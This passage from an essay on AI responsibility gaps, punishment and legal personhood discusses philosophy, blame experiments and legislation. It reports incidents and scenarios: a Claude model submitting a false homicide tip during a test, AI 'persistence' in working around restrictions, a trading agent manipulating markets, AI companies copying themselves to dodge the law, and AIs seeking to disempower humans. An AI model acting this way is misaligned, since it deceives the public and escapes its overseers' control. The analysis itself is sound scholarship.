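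The first complaint is about wording, and List and Pettit could avoid it by speaking of actions for which some agent is responsible. The second is more serious, and is a decisive objection to starting with a harm, subtracting the blame that people deserve, and assigning the rest to a company or a machine. But the idea of a shortfall need not be confused if we define it by Himmelreich's third condition. It makes sense to say that a nurse would have been responsible for this death but that nobody actually is. Bhargava and Velasquez can still deny that anything has gone wrong when this happens, and the bear example supports them.

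In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that AI does not open a special technological gap because our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to take in new technologies. The history of corporate crime shows that these practices do change, but they can also be extended too far. An army that always blamed the officer would always have someone to blame, but Sparrow's complaint was that this would be unfair. Closing a gap fairly requires someone who deserves the blame, and flexible practices alone do not ensure that there is one.

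In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who worry about gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they are bad. The second question is harder to answer. Suppose self-driving cars killed half as many people as human drivers do, but nobody was to blame for most of the remaining deaths. It would be perverse to go back to human drivers, and let more people die, just so that someone could be blamed. A gap could still be a real loss for the victims' families, who might want somebody to admit fault and apologise, as James Murphy wanted from Mitsubishi. But in this example, the lives saved clearly matter more than that loss.

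### The Philadelphia police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a website where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. The most detailed account is *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI misbehaviour. The model wrote that it might have information about a case, and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

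Anthropic had set the task, although nobody had asked for a false tip. It was running an automated test in which the model had to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign in anywhere, open an account, give personal details or send anything destructive, but had not told it to stay away from forms.

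The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Anthropic discovered what had happened on 28 September, 72 days after the event. It told the police on 7 October by most accounts, though a note in its own report gives 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

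No one could have foreseen this particular tip, since the model reached the page by chance, but Anthropic could have foreseen this kind of event. If a model is allowed to submit forms and performs invented tasks on enough random webpages, it will eventually submit made-up information through a form that matters to somebody. The ban on purchases and destructive submissions shows that someone had already thought about effects on the outside world. From 30 July, when it reported more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also had a reason to check its other tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) refers to those incidents and describes its own cases as having had "minimal real-world impact".

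### Does Anthropic's responsibility leave a remainder?

The case plausibly meets Himmelreich's first condition. The model took in the contents of a page, chose a task and carried it out, so it acted at least in a minimal sense. Nothing in the published accounts shows that it judged the tip to be right or wrong. Someone who thinks the model was only a tool will say there was no agent and therefore no gap, as with a toaster that starts a fire.

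Whether the third condition is met depends on how we describe what the model did. French's account of companies relied on Davidson's point that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. The model may have filled in a form intentionally without intentionally deceiving the police. A person who knowingly invented a witness report about a murder would be seriously to blame, but a trainee who filled in the same form as an exercise, without realising that it was live, would be careless at worst. Anthropic's explanation, which Bot Mutiny quotes, favours the second comparison. Anthropic says that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone, but that its view may change with further analysis.

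Fortune also reports Anthropic's broader explanation that most of the incidents it disclosed were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the tip poorly, because the model's instructions did not cover forms and so it had not run into a restriction. The instructions therefore seem more important in this case than any persistence by the model.

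As for the second condition, people at Anthropic played all three of List's roles. Somebody ran the test, somebody allowed it to use live websites, and somebody wrote the instructions. Each may have made only a small mistake. One employee could have assumed that random pages would be harmless, while another assumed that a colleague was reading the transcripts. If so, an individualist would have to say that several people were slightly careless and nobody was more careless than that.

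The company, by contrast, chose the task and its limits, had records of what the model did, and could have kept the test off the live internet. Bot Mutiny reports that the company later turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If companies can be responsible at all, Anthropic is a good candidate for blame, both for the careless test and for taking so long to notice. Fortune reports that the police directed their criticism at technology companies and told them to take "all appropriate steps" to stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

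Whether any blame is missing depends on whether we should compare the model to the trainee or to the liar. If the right comparison is the trainee, no blame is missing, because Anthropic's carelessness is at least as bad as the trainee's would have been. If it is the liar, some blame is missing, because Anthropic did not lie to the police or decide that they should receive a false report. Being careless about what a model sends to strangers is a different wrong from inventing a witness, and blaming Anthropic more for its carelessness would not make it guilty of the lie.

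The trainee is the better comparison on the available evidence, so the case probably left no gap in responsibility once we count the company. That could change if further analysis found that the model represented the police as readers who would believe it, because it would then have done something much more like lying. Even then, we could not conclude that the model was to blame without knowing whether it could judge that deceiving the police was wrong and act on that judgment. If it could not, nobody would bear the liar's share of the blame.

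Suppose the tip had reached a detective and led to the arrest of an innocent man. The harm would have been far greater, and Anthropic would have owed far more in apology and repair, but the instructions would have been no more careless. If we assumed that the amount of blame must match the amount of harm, we would conclude that much of the blame was unassigned and start looking for someone to take it, which is the error that Bhargava and Velasquez describe.

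### From missing blame to missing control

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there are no responsibility gaps. When a machine causes harm, either the harm is blameless, or people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. We should worry instead about whether the machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. If it does, it has a control gap, meaning that the control it exercises falls short of the reasons-responsive control it ought to imitate. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp borrow this standard from Fischer and Ravizza, who call it guidance control, but do not require the machine to be a moral agent.

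The proposal suits the Philadelphia case well. A careful person would have treated the subject of the page as a reason not to submit an invented report. The model did not, whatever it understood about the police. We can identify this failure and try to correct it without settling whether the model was lying or how much blame each employee deserves. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic says it has built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases it disclosed. Those results are encouraging for the known cases, but we can't infer from them how the tools will handle kinds of forms and websites that nobody has yet thought to include.

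Control gaps also explain how the bear differs from a hospital robot. Nobody built the bear or gave it a job, so no standard of control applies to it. Such a standard does apply to the robot, and its manufacturer can improve the next model even if nobody was at fault for the last one.

But Hindriks and Veluwenkamp have not ruled out responsibility gaps in Himmelreich's sense. When they call a harm blameless, they accept that nobody is to blame for what a machine did, and a person who did the same might still have been responsible. They deny only that blame is appropriate but missing in such cases. A control gap can also exist when nobody is at fault. If the hospital robot had a dangerous flaw that no reasonable test could have revealed, it would have exposed every patient to an unacceptable risk, but everyone involved would have had a good excuse. They would lose that excuse once they learned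 of the flaw and kept the robot running.

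## What would blaming or punishing an AI system achieve?

If investigators found that the hospital robot could judge that the overdose was wrong but gave it anyway, the robot might be responsible for the patient's death. The family might still wonder what they would gain by shouting at it, and a court would have to work out what punishing it could mean.

### Blameworthy, but not a target for anger

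An agent is blameworthy if it did wrong and met the conditions for responsibility. It is a fitting target of blame only if it makes sense to direct that blame at it. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) argues that a company can be blameworthy without being a fitting target of anger. He was living in New Orleans during the Deepwater Horizon spill, and recalls that everyone was angry but nobody knew where to aim it. Some people boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years before, so the boycott hurt the independent owners.

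Shoemaker tries to identify the aim of angry blame by looking at what makes people give it up. If a friend breaks a promise to help you move house, an apology or an offer of money may help, but psychologists have found that sincere remorse is the best predictor of forgiveness. Shoemaker defines remorse as something that has to be felt, so people who are angry at BP are demanding something it cannot give, however much money it pays.

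Protest requires less of its target. A slave who condemns his owner is standing up for himself, even if the owner is only amused. When protesters do ask for something, they ask for a change of conduct, which companies can provide. Shoemaker concludes that companies are answerable, because they can weigh reasons and act on them, but not accountable, because they lack empathy. Disapproval and protest are therefore appropriate responses to BP, but anger is not.

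Gunnar Björnsson asked Shoemaker why anyone would need more from BP if it sincerely brought in independent experts, repaired what it could, and met regularly to consider what it should have done differently. Shoemaker answers that this would satisfy protest but not anger. He says that if he then began to doubt BP's sincerity, no further fact would settle the matter. This seems too strong. We could find out whether BP would keep paying after the press lost interest, which is much of what people want to know when they ask if an apology is sincere. Shoemaker partly concedes the point. He says a company could become accountable to some degree by installing a "commitment device", a response to its own wrongdoing that starts automatically and costs the company enough to convince people.

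An AI system that could weigh moral reasons would be in much the same position as BP. Today's chatbots often apologise and change their answer when a user objects, which may already make them look like good targets for protest. But unless the product has a memory, the change lasts only as long as the conversation, and other copies carry on as before. A user who wants a lasting change has to complain to the developer. It is also unclear what could serve as an expensive commitment device for a system that owns nothing.

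Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, argues that a company can be a fitting target of blame without being a moral agent. Hormio imagines Atlantis, an online retailer whose warehouse workers keep getting injured because it spends as little as possible on safety. Its conduct expresses the position that these workers don't matter much, so they can sensibly blame it. Hormio calls anything that can hold and express such positions a moral actor, and suggests that AI might qualify as it becomes more sophisticated. But the account relies on the moral agency of the company's members, so it would need a different basis to cover AI.

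### What punishment is for

Punishment goes further than blame because it imposes a loss. The table lists the main aims people have given for punishment, along with compensation, which is not strictly punishment but often accompanies it.

| Aim | Must the target be able to suffer? | Measure against a company | Nearest measure against an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving wrongdoers what they deserve | Probably | A fine, though only people feel it | None that is obvious |
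| Protesting against the wrong | No | A public conviction | A public finding against the system |
| Deterring future wrongs | No, but it must anticipate losses | The threat of a fine | A penalty that enters its calculations |
| Reforming the wrongdoer | No | New managers and procedures | Retraining |
| Compensating victims | No, but it needs assets | Damages | Loss of any assets it controls |
| Incapacitating the wrongdoer | No | Loss of a licence, or dissolution | Restriction or withdrawal |

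Desert is the hardest justification for punishment to apply to machines. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their guilt. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher warned that robots would open a "retribution gap": people who are harmed want to see a wrongdoer punished, but the robot is not a proper subject of punishment and the people behind it may not deserve any. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) adds that victims may then feel they have not received justice. A retribution gap can exist without a responsibility gap. If the hospital robot were to blame for the overdose but could not suffer, the family would still have no suitable target for retribution.

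Lawyers have long made a similar complaint about companies, which have no soul to damn and no body to kick. The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro adapted the saying for the title of an essay on robots, *A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn*. A robot has a body, but punishing it achieves little if it doesn't fear pain, confinement or death, and a chatbot has no body at all.

Retribution is supposed to make the wrongdoer worse off, and that may take more than frustrating its goals. A fine frustrates a company's aim of making a profit, but if List and Pettit are right that companies are not moral patients, a company has no welfare of its own to reduce. Likewise, deleting an unfeeling trading program frustrates whatever goal it had without reducing its welfare. A machine that could suffer would close the retribution gap, but we would then have to justify hurting it, as we do with people.

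Condemnation is easier to extend to machines, because a court can condemn an act whether or not the offender feels ashamed. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* makes a coherent case for convicting AI systems in much the same way as corporations, citing deterrence and the value of expressing condemnation. But it rejects the idea because the legal changes would be radical and possibly costly, and it prefers modest changes to the laws that apply to people.

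### Punishing a company to move its members

Pettit's practical argument for blaming companies, that it encourages shareholders to keep the managers in check, relies on a financial incentive. If a court punishes only the managers, shareholders can replace them and carry on, but if it punishes the company, the shareholders themselves lose money, and shareholders in similar companies see what happened.

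The legal scholar John Hasnas, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, accepts that this works. But he objects that it is unjust collective punishment, because it hurts people who had no part in the wrong. Employees may lose their jobs, and customers may pay higher prices.

A defender of Pettit might reply that sending a burglar to prison also hurts his children, and nobody calls that collective punishment. But the court does not imprison the burglar so that his children will suffer and keep him in order, whereas on Pettit's argument, punishing a corporation works through the shareholders' loss. A better reply is that the shareholders are not wholly innocent, since they had some power over the board and profited when it cut corners. That may justify their losses, but it doesn't justify the harm to a warehouse worker who loses her job.

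As Bhargava and Velasquez point out, neither the argument nor the objection applies to an AI system, which has no members to influence or hurt. Withdrawing a model might make its developer more careful, but that works by putting pressure on the developer, which a court could do directly. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote a book on the law of artificial agents, suggest that punishing one AI agent could deter others if they were intelligent enough, just as companies take notice when courts punish other companies. For that to work, the other agents would have to learn of the punishment and have some reason to avoid it.

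### Can penalties deter a machine?

In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue that some machines would be easier to deter than people. They define a hard AI crime as an act by an AI agent that would be a crime if a human did it, and for which no human is criminally responsible. Their example is a trading agent whose only goal is to make a profit. It learns to mislead the market by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. Nobody told it to do this, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Nerantzi and Sartor do not think the agent is to blame, because it cannot respond to moral reasons, but they think it could be deterred because it can respond to costs. They call such an agent a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

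The agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. In their example, honest trading is worth 2. Manipulation is worth 10 if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because detection damages the trader's reputation. The chance of detection is 20%. The expected utility of manipulation is therefore

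- without a penalty: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, so the agent manipulates the market;
- with a penalty of 100: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (8 − 100) = −10.4, so the agent trades honestly.

At this rate of detection, any penalty above 38 would be enough. But if the chance of detection fell below about 8%, even a penalty of 100 would not be enough. Deterrence depends on the agent's own estimate of that chance, so a penalty would do little to deter an agent that expected to avoid detection.

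Nerantzi and Sartor argue that a *machina economica* can be deterred by threats without raising two familiar objections to treating people this way. One is that people are poor at weighing the consequences of crime, which a *machina economica* does well. The other is Hegel's complaint that ruling people by threats alone treats them like dogs facing a raised stick, but a *machina economica* has no moral rights to violate. They describe the penalty as a negative consequence that the agent takes into account, not as a punishment. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI crime* project also holds that we can deter AI agents but not punish them. It reserves punishment for people who fail to build in such a deterrent or who delegate carelessly.

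The proposal requires developers to first build an agent that counts its user's losses as a cost. A developer who can do that might instead forbid manipulation. Nerantzi and Sartor consider this option, but think a single calculation of costs may be technically simpler than a separate set of legal rules, and may better handle cases where breaking a rule is justified. However, an agent that decides this way will break the law whenever it expects to profit. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes how agents could instead be designed to accept the law from an "internal point of view", and so obey it without sanctions and respect its purpose as well as its wording.

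A trading agent with an explicit utility function is also quite unlike a language model, which does not normally calculate expected fines when choosing its words. *Deviant Machines* (2026) finds no evidence in its incident record that AI systems anticipate sanctions, and warns that penalties in training may teach them to evade detection instead of behaving better.

### Retraining, withdrawal and loss of assets

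Krook (2026) asks in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* which AI system we would punish. If we punish a running copy, the user can open a new chat or a new account and commit the same crime again. If we punish the whole model, we also punish copies that did nothing wrong. This resembles Hasnas's complaint about companies, but the copies would be wronged only if they were moral patients. The people who relied on the model would lose something either way.

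Retraining is the closest equivalent to reform, but an offender who reforms recognizes that he did wrong, whereas a provider may retrain a model just as readily to fix a harmless bug. Withdrawing a system from use does not depend on its guilt either. We take a car with faulty brakes off the road without blaming the car. The fact that these measures work on AI systems is therefore no evidence that the systems are to blame.

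A penalty could take assets only from an AI system that controlled some. Krook considers a proposal by Arbel and colleagues for companies run by AI systems. A court could fine these companies until they were bankrupt, which could compensate victims and stop the systems from acting. The fines could also deter the systems if they wanted the money for their own goals. Krook still sees gaps in the proposal and thinks we should look to the human users as well.

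### Whom do people blame?

People already blame machines, though philosophers may disagree about whether a machine can deserve it. Stuart and Kneer ran one of the first experiments to compare a human, a company and a robot. They recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept the 513 who passed their checks. Each read a story in which Jarvis, who manages potato fields, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company, or a robot able to make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and depending on the weather, the pollution made either many people ill or no one. Each of the 12 versions had about 43 readers.

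Readers used seven-point scales to rate the wrongness of the act, Jarvis's blame, and Jarvis's knowledge and desires. The table gives each factor's effect as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the factor accounts for after setting aside the effects of the other factors.

| Rating | Human, company or robot | Knew or did not know | Harm or no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 0.001 | 0.189 | 0.018 |
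| How much blame Jarvis deserves | 0.038 | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Jarvis knew about the pollution | 0.009 | 0.574 | 0.002 |
| Jarvis wanted to pollute | 0.006 | 0.132 | 0.000 |

What Jarvis knew affected readers' judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Readers were about as willing to say that the robot knew something as that the human did. When Stuart and Kneer offered them weaker wording, such as "had information", they did not prefer it for the robot. They blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less.

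The robot also received less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once there are victims, people start looking for a human who is really responsible. The drop in blame needs confirming, because it was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078).

Other comparisons of humans and machines have had mixed results. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people blame artificial agents less than humans in some studies, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI system that was asked to make money and did so by hacking bank accounts. The participants blamed the system more than the user who had asked. According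 to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people generally see AI systems as having moderate moral agency but little moral patiency, which is roughly how List and Pettit see companies.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a machine's share of the blame when the machine cannot legally bear it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. After some training in what counts as legal fault, participants divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the system in at least one case.

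The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. One participant had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. With the system excluded, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%.

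In 71 (73%) of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the system, participants moved some of its share of the fault to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company. Many of these participants had just scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After accounting for this, the victim's or the user's share still rose in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). Some participants may have changed their minds, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the system still on the list.

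Participants also rated how far the AI systems they use can feel pleasure and pain. Two thirds answered "not at all" to both, and the ratings were almost unrelated to how much fault participants gave the system (a correlation of 0.11). But participants were judging legal fault, which concerns care and foresight, and they might have answered differently if asked whether they were angry.

### What such judgments can tell us

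These experiments are good evidence of how people assign blame. They can help a court predict how jurors will treat a deployer, or help a company anticipate that customers will blame its chatbot. But they do not show that an AI system is a fitting target of blame, just as the old trials of pigs did not show that pigs were guilty. Stuart and Kneer accept that their participants may be mistaken, but add that the "court of public opinion" often decides who is blameworthy. The public does decide who gets blamed, but its opinion can't settle who deserves blame, because the public can blame people unfairly.

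The judgments also don't show what machines are like inside. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* separates the question of whether a system is sentient from how people experience it, since people readily see feelings and intentions in things that may have neither. The experiments do count against the claim that blaming an unfeeling thing makes no sense, because ordinary speakers do it without apparent difficulty, but a practice that makes sense can still be a moral mistake.

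### Blaming the machine to protect people

Danaher also worried about scapegoats, because a company could shift blame onto an autonomous machine. Velasquez similarly objects to blaming companies because he fears that the individuals who did wrong will escape. Bhargava and Velasquez think this objection does not apply to AI, because nobody else carries out the machine's act. But although the hospital's managers did not measure out the overdose, they chose the robot and decided how closely to supervise it, and they could use its guilt to distract attention from those decisions. Nguyen and colleagues observe that an employer generally cannot escape liability by saying that an employee acted on his own initiative. If the law treated AI systems like employees, a company could not escape liability by citing its system's autonomy either.

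There is also the moral reply that people can share blame without dividing it. Each of the two thieves who carried off the safe is fully to blame for the theft. An employer who knowingly sends out a drunk driver is not less to blame just because the driver is too. Similarly, a robot could be blameworthy for an overdose without reducing the blame on managers who ignored its earlier mistakes.

The mock jurors' percentages had to add up to 100, so every point they gave the machine reduced someone else's share. Moral blame has no fixed total, but people may still feel less angry with a company if they can also be angry with a machine. An experiment could test this by asking people to rate each party separately. If it is true, we would have a reason to be careful in how we talk about guilty machines, but it would not excuse the managers.

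## Should an AI system be a legal person, as a corporation is?

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system is yet a legal person, so courts cannot order one to pay for harm it caused. A legislature could grant AI systems that status. Legislatures already let companies hold rights and owe debts, and they did so without first asking whether a company can tell right from wrong.

### What a company gets from legal personhood

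Legal personhood means holding legal rights and duties in one's own name. A company with this status can own a warehouse, sign a lease and sue a supplier. Its customers can sue it, and it can outlive all its founders. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) traces the idea to medieval guilds and church bodies. Pope Innocent IV wrote a commentary in 1250 that is usually credited with the notion of a *persona ficta*, or fictional person. The notion explained how a monastery could have rights. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, point out that he thought these rights differed in kind from a human's, because a monastery has no soul.

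Most business companies also have limited liability, so if a company owes more than it owns, its creditors normally can't take the shareholders' houses. Limited liability is separate from legal personhood. In England, people could register a company as a legal person from 1844, but Parliament did not let ordinary shareholders limit their liability until 1855. So a legislature could make AI systems legal persons without limiting their owners' liability.

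Legal personhood does not require sentience or moral agency. A newly registered company with no staff, money or plans is a legal person, although it cannot judge anything right or wrong and meets none of List's conditions for responsibility. A newborn baby is also a legal person but not a moral agent. Semler's imagined robot, by contrast, might be morally responsible for its actions and still have no standing in court.

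### Electronic persons and automated companies

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. One was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. They argued that company law is a poor model for robots because it assumes that human beings represent and direct the company. The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

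More recent proposals would let an AI system run a company without changing the system's own legal status. On 29 May 2026 the government of Javier Milei sent Argentina's Congress a bill to overhaul companies law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would allow automated companies, which iProfesional's *Habilitarían empresas manejadas por inteligencia artificial y sin empleados* (2026) describes as digital entities that autonomous systems administer. It would also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, in which code on a blockchain carries out decisions.

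The official draft of the bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), does not seem to make AI a legal person, although some press reports say that it does. Under its first article, a company exists when one or more persons commit themselves to contribute to a lawful activity, share in the benefits and bear the losses. An automated company would therefore need an owner who was already a legal person, although that owner could presumably be another company. Article 260 also requires decentralised organisations to have human administrators. Daniel Vítolo, who used to head Argentina's company regulator, told Perfil in *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the media had exaggerated what the bill proposes. He would go further than the bill and give AI legal personality so that the state could regulate it.

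The bill has not become law. At a Senate hearing in June, the minister responsible defended it against objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, as Muñoz (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. Committee debate then stalled and resumed in August, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Senado*. It was still a bill in late September, when experts quoted by Pessarini (2026) in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* warned that it would turn Argentina into a laboratory of artificial impunity. A rival bill in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación), also allows automated companies but adds rules on identifying the real owners and on human responsibility.

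Delaware, where many American companies are registered, is considering a trial of "artificial intelligence companies". An AI agent would manage each company's day-to-day affairs, and the company could own property, sue and be sued in its own name (Fortune, 2026). A draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly (2026) would create a committee to approve and supervise the companies in the trial. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that applicants could ask for exemptions from state regulations, and that owners would have the usual protection from the company's debts. Legislators will probably take up the bill in 2027.

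Other states have barred AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with such bans. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes some of the sponsors, including an Idaho senator who wrote that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms", and a Utah representative who said that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". If these statements meant that only human beings can be legal persons, they would also exclude companies, which both states still recognize as legal persons. The bans also do little to stop an ordinary company from letting software run it, since the legal person would be the company.

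### Personhood as a bundle

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It then harms someone, and there is nobody else to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem, since a ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind foreign shell companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and, if nobody comes to settle the claim, sell it to pay the victims. No one has to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an ownerless AI system's money or "arrest" its software.

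Leibo and colleagues think of personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assembles to solve a particular problem. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to protect it, because local Māori regard it as an ancestor and have duties to care for it. Maritime law can treat a ship as a legal person for a different purpose, which is to make it answerable for damage. Since the bundle can vary, a legislature could make an AI system pay damages without giving it a vote, which Leibo and colleagues call "sanctionability without suffrage". The system would also have to be "addressable", meaning that people could identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. A public register like those for companies could help make it so.

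The comparison with ships is persuasive about what legislatures can do, but how well seizure would work as a remedy depends on how much an AI system resembles a ship. A ship is worth money and can be in only one place at a time. A court that seizes a program may find that other copies are still running and that nobody wants to buy the one it holds. The remedy works best when the system has assets that a court can reach.

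Leibo and colleagues also claim more broadly that moral personhood, like legal personhood, is a status that communities confer rather than a fact they discover. This is much harder to accept. Legislatures that treated slaves as property were morally mistaken about people who were already moral persons, and would have been even if everyone in power had found the arrangement useful. But the proposal about ownerless AI does not need this broader claim, because a court can seize a program's money whatever the truth about moral personhood.

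Salib and Goldstein (2026) have a different reason for giving AI systems some of the rights that companies have, which is to keep humans safe. They model the relationship between humans and advanced AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by trying to disempower the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to the resulting conflict. If AIs could make contracts and own property, peaceful trade would become more valuable, and both sides would have more to lose by attacking. This works only if the AIs have goals that trade can serve and expect to gain more from trading than from taking everything. Otherwise, owning property might make them more dangerous opponents.

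### Could an unfeeling machine deserve to be a person?

All these proposals justify AI personhood by what it would do for human beings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that some future systems could be persons with claims of their own, even if they felt nothing. They rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that two "moral powers" are enough to make someone a full and equal member of society:

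- A sense of justice: the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and to act on them.
- A conception of the good: the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. Adding sentience as a further requirement for being a person would commit citizens to a disputed view of the mind, and Rawls wanted an account of persons that they could share despite their disagreements about religion and metaphysics. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think that human dignity comes from our ability to reason and act morally, not from qualities we share with animals such as shrimp.

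Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe that current AI systems have the two powers, or that the powers will appear unless someone deliberately builds them in. A copy of a model that runs for a few minutes is also a poor candidate, since people exercise these powers over a whole life. If someone did build a suitable system, they tentatively recommend accepting it as a person but rethinking what persons owe one another. They do not want to simply extend human rights to machines, because machines differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time and in what they need to keep existing.

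The sense of justice is close to the moral understanding that Semler's robot was supposed to have, so the same arguments apply to it. The conception of the good raises a new difficulty. A company like Acme can revise and pursue its aims, yet List and Pettit deny that Acme has any claims for its own sake. If this power involves only revising and pursuing aims, a well-organised company might be an equal member of society, which few people would accept. If it involves something more, that must be something an unfeeling machine could have and a company could not.

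Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, take the opposite view of sentience. They argue that humans have natural rights because each is a lasting subject of experiences that can be good or bad. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness the networks did have would be the wrong kind, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms, with no single enduring subject. But the lack of a conscious subject cannot be their reason for refusing AI systems the personhood that companies have, since companies are not conscious subjects either.

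This difference affects how easily the state could reverse a grant of personhood. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that the state creates corporate persons and may dissolve them at its discretion, but cannot revoke a human being's fundamental rights. Shutting down a machine that was only a corporate person would therefore violate no basic right, while shutting down one of Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's artificial persons would need a much stronger justification.

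### A company that nobody can send to prison

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to legal personhood for AI because AI agents cannot face the ordinary penalties that restrain people. The Future of Life Institute quotes his warning about corporations that would be "lobbying politicians, suing you in court" with no human behind them. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that when a human-run company breaks the law, the people who control it may suffer too. They can lose money or their jobs, and some go to prison.

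Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports on a paper by Hoel and Aguirre about companies run entirely by AI, which they call "machine corporations" or M-corps. The worst that can happen to an M-corp is a fine or dissolution, so it can break a rule whenever it expects the profit to exceed the fine. A human manager would also have to consider the risk of prison. Prosecutors would have trouble proving what an M-corp intended, because the evidence might be spread over millions of reasoning logs.

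Fines might still deter some machines, such as Nerantzi and Sartor's trading agent. Most executives of companies that break rules never go to prison. So Harari's objection does not show that every penalty would fail, but it does mean that punishment would rely heavily on fines and dissolution.

Copying makes legal sanctions less effective. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group challenges the case in several courts and moves assets to sister companies, including new ones set up to receive them. The state keeps its legal power to dissolve any company it created, but dissolving a company achieves little if its business has already moved to another one. People can do the same with shell companies,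 but they need accountants, lawyers and time. An AI system could do much of this work itself, and it would not need to persuade its copies to take part.

Hoel and Aguirre also fear a slippery slope. In the United States, companies have acquired more rights than they need for trade. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court affirmed corporations' freedom of speech in 2010 and recognised religious claims by privately held corporations in 2014. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, concludes that an AI running a company would inherit all the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. Strictly speaking, these rights would still belong to the company, just as its factory belongs to it and not to a human director. But this distinction protects nobody if no human supervises the AI that decides how to spend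 the money.

It is less certain whether limited rights would lead to full human rights. Companies have been legal persons for centuries and still cannot vote. But a chatbot seems much more human to people than a company does, and it can argue for its own rights. If AI systems got the vote, they could outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

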